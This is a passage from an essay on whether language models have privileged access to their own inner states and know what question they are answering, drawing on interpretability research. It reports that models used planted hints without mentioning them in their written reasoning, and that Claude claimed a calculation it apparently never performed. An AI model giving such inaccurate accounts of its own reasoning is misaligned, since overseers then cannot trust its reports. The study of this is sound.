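Aoki and colleagues designed a test that a model couldn't pass by reading the transcript. They told the model to repeat one fixed sentence up to 50 times and to raise the score it received after each repetition. The score depended on a hidden feature of the model's activity, such as how positively it represented the sentence. Four open models showed only small and inconsistent effects. However, the test measured control, and being able to detect a state doesn't require being able to change it. People can tell that they are hungry, for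 example, without being able to stop the hunger. Injection experiments meet the conditions for privileged access because the text is the same with and without the injection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

Knowing which question one is answering usually doesn't require privileged access. If a customer asks a shop assistant how much carpet to buy, anyone listening knows what the question was. A model that could learn about its question only by reading the conversation would be in much the same position as that listener. So models with these failures may still know what people are asking them. Privileged access matters when the transcript leaves open how the model took the question, as the reply "three" did when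 the football club's secretary asked about coaches.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a model's reports about itself, however well they match its internal states, aren't commitments the way a person's are. When a person says what they were doing, other people can challenge them, ask for reasons and hold them to it. This may be a good reason not to hold a model responsible for its answers, but it is less clear why it should matter to knowledge. Someone doing a crossword alone knows which clue they are answering, even if nobody will ask them to defend their answer.

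### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings.

Models can fail to report what influenced their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which the right option came first in every example, and models then tended to pick the first option in new questions. In other experiments, researchers planted hints about the answer, and models used them but usually didn't mention doing so in their written reasoning. Lederman and Mahowald compare their own results with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may notice that something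 has affected them and then make up what it was.

The shoppers were wrong about why they chose the pair on the right, but they knew that someone had asked them which pair was best. Similarly, Claude could be wrong about how it reached its answer when it described carrying the 1, and still know what question it was answering.

People seem to be more reliable when they describe steps they take deliberately. For example, a pupil who says they carried the 1 usually did. A model's closest equivalent may be the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and the evidence on whether that reasoning is accurate is mixed. Anthropic found that Claude's written steps matched its internal computation when it worked out the square root of 0.64, but when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of.

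### Which abilities have the tests shown?

We can now compare these results with the abilities that we would expect of a host who knew what they were adding up.

| Ability | Result so far | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | Untested as self-knowledge | Models can repeat a question, but these studies didn't check whether the restatement came from the state that guided the answer |
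| Say what would count as a wrong answer | Largely untested | Calibration shows that a model can estimate whether it is right, not that it knows what would make it wrong |
| Tell the question apart from another that needs the same sum | Shown inside the model for narrow questions | Extra activity when the sum gives a journal's year, and task vectors |
| Notice when the procedure doesn't fit | Not shown reliably | Claude declined to guess Batkin's sport, but claimed a cosine calculation that left no trace |
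| Pose a new question | Shown in a case study | Claude chose a useful question to ask a patient |

The last result also comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It suggested vision problems, which are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition the description hadn't named. The researchers found activity in the model that represented pre-eclampsia, and when they suppressed it, the model suggested asking about her appetite instead. So the model's choice of question depended on its internal representation of the likely diagnosis.

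Self-reflection also includes representing one's own reasoning. Claude was wrong about how it did addition, while Atkinson and colleagues' model was largely right about how it made its choices. This may be because the second model used much the same internal states to make its choices and to report on them.

Researchers could test whether this is also true of questions. They could ask a model how many coaches the football club needs, and find the internal state that differs depending on whether it takes "coaches" to mean buses or trainers. They could then switch that state without changing the text, and ask the model which question it had answered. If its report changed, a critic could say that they had only planted the word "trainers", as Lindsey planted "bread". So they would also have to check whether the switch changed the rest of the answer, for example by making the model stop recommending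 extra room for the kit bags.
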